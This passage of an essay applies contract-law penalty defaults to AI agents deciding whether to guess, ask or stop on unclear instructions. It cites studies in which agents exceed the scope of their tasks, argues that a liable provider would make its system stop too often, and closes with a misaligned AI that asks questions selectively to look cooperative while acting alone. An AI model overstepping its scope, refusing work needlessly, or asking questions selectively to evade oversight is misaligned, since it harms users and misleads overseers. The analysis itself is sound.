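You can't tell from an approval rate how many users read the prompt. Suppose that users who read it approve the right proposals and reject the wrong ones, and that the rest approve everything. If 80% of the proposals are right, the approval rate is 80% plus a fifth of u, the share of users who don't read the prompt. An approval rate of 93% then means that u is 0.65, and stopping would be better than asking in the basic example. But if 93% of the proposals are right, every user could be reading every prompt and the approval rate would be the same. The average loss from guessing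 would then be 7, so stopping, at a loss of 10, would never be the best choice.

The figure also concerns requests to approve a particular command, which a user can accept with one key. Questions like "which of these three backups?" are harder to answer without reading. Researchers could measure u by slipping an obviously wrong proposal in among the ordinary ones and counting how many users approve it.

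The experiments by Ji, Huang, Pu, Li and their colleagues used either a simulated user or none, so they can't show whether a system that stops at an unclear instruction leads real people to write fuller ones.

### Users who don't know the default

Ignorance of the default rule is a smaller problem for AI systems than for contract law, because an AI system can announce its default when the rule applies. For example, it can tell the user that it found three backups and will delete none until he names one. The user doesn't need to have known the rule or thought about the problem beforehand, and the message tells him how to proceed. The survey of workers in St. Louis suggests that timing matters, since most respondents disbelieved a general disclaimer in a personnel manual. A notice about the user's own three backups is harder to ignore than a general warning on the day he first uses the system.

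The announcement only works for gaps the system detects, which seems to exclude most missing constraints, and only if the user is there to read it. If he leaves the system running overnight and it stops at midnight, he loses the night's work, while answering a question before he leaves might take a minute. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients disclosed after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so much of what a system needs may be available early.

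Users may also not know which details the system needs. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a way to work out what instructions for a given kind of task should include. When users followed its guidelines, the models' performance improved by between 15% and 82% on average. When models used the guidelines to decide what to ask, the share of incomplete programming problems they solved at the first attempt rose by 33 percentage points. Telling people what to specify can therefore achieve some of what a penalty would, at least for kinds of task that designers have studied in advance.

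### Whether a penalty is necessary

Maskin's objection to penalty defaults is stronger here than in contract law. His discount for shippers worked only if disclosure cost very little. That condition holds here, since answering a question costs the user 2 in the example and saves him 20. The user needs no discount, because he gets the whole benefit of a correct result. He also has no reason to lie about which backup he wants, whereas a shipper could gain by overstating his losses.

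The case for a penalty therefore rests on users answering questions without reading them, and there may be a less burdensome remedy. Suppose users answer half of all yes-or-no questions without reading them, so that the expected loss from asking is 12. The system could instead make the user choose from a list with no option selected in advance. If the effort of choosing counts as a loss of 4 and the unread share falls to 10%, the expected loss from asking is 6, which is less than the 10 for stopping. Ayres's stricter altering rules work in the same way.

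A list of options won't help if the system can't tell what the options are. When an instruction is so vague that no short question would make it clear, stopping may be the only way to get the missing information from the user.

### "Use your judgement"

A user who is tired of stops can opt out of them entirely by putting "use your judgement" in every instruction, saving it once in the settings, or choosing a mode in which the system never asks for confirmation. The system then guesses every time, and the average cost returns to 20.

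With the example's figures, a user would be wrong to opt out of stops, because guesses cost him 20 on average and stops only 10. He may opt out anyway if he thinks the system guesses wrongly less than 10% of the time. He would be right to opt out if a mistake costs him less than 50, since guesses then cost him less than 10 on average. Opting out for one such task is useful and even informative, but a standing opt-out also covers the rare task in which a mistake costs 1,000.

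Designers therefore have to consider how many users will react this way. If users add the phrase to a share b of instructions because of the stops, the average loss from a stopping default is 10 + 10b. When half of all answers are unread, the average loss from asking is 12, so stopping is better only if b is below one in five.

One solution is to limit what "use your judgement" can override. A system could follow that instruction for any action it can undo, but still require the user to name anything it would delete permanently. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should block the most destructive commands or require outside confirmation, whatever the model does. A block that no instruction can lift is a mandatory rule, and it will sometimes stop a user who knows what he wants.

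### What designers know about users

Schwartz and Scott object that rule-makers lack the information to choose a good penalty default, and the same objection applies to designers of AI systems. In the table of costs, the best default depends on the cost of a mistake and the share of answers that go unread. A designer has to choose the default before knowing whether a vague instruction will concern a scratch folder or a company's customer records.

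Designers have some advantages over the professors and lawyers who draft commercial codes, since they can run experiments on their own systems and see how often users correct or undo the results. But they can't see how much harm an uncorrected mistake did, or whether the user noticed it. A designer who relied on corrections would probably conclude that missing constraints do little harm.

A system may also be able to judge the stakes from the task itself. Ji and colleagues found that systems exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when a task concerned a single object, such as a build file or a project ticket. The figures were 59.8% and 77.2% in the two categories that involved shared controls, such as the routing of a website's traffic. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in these shared-control tasks. A default of guessing on single-object tasks, and asking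 or stopping on shared-control ones, would require far less information than estimating each user's costs.

Even a simple default may need different settings for different models. In AM-Bench, switching from one harness to another raised one model's success rate on the incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1.

### Who pays

A stop penalises the user, who knows more about what he wants. But the provider knows much more about the system, including how often it guesses wrongly. Ayres and Gertner would set the default against the repeat player, here the provider. The provider loses very little from a stop unless the customer leaves. The insurers Boardman describes could tolerate a harsh rule because their customers ultimately paid for it. Providers would have even less reason to object to stops, because the customer bears the loss directly.

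Making providers pay for wrong guesses would encourage them to be careful, perhaps too careful. In the basic example, a provider that was liable for every mistake would expect to pay 20 if its system guessed, 20u if it asked, and nothing if it stopped. It would therefore stop whenever any answers went unread, even if u was only 0.1 and asking would cost users 4 instead of 10. A provider with no liability has a bias towards acting if customers judge its system by how many tasks it finishes. Ji and colleagues suggest that training has a similar effect, because rewards for completing tasks favour systems that act. They propose rewarding systems for asking when the object or scope is unclear and for acting when the instruction is fully specified.

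A liable provider could also disclaim liability in its terms of service, as a carrier prints a limit on its liability on every consignment note. If courts enforced the disclaimer, the user would again bear the losses from mistakes.

In one situation, the system itself might be the informed party. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a powerful future system that pursues its own goals and has some estimate of what people want. The further its goals are from people's, the more it loses when a person overrules it. Willingness to seek human input might therefore separate well-aligned systems from badly aligned ones, much as willingness to pay for fuller cover separates shippers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that counting a system's questions wouldn't be enough, because it could ask about matters where it had little to lose and act alone on the rest.
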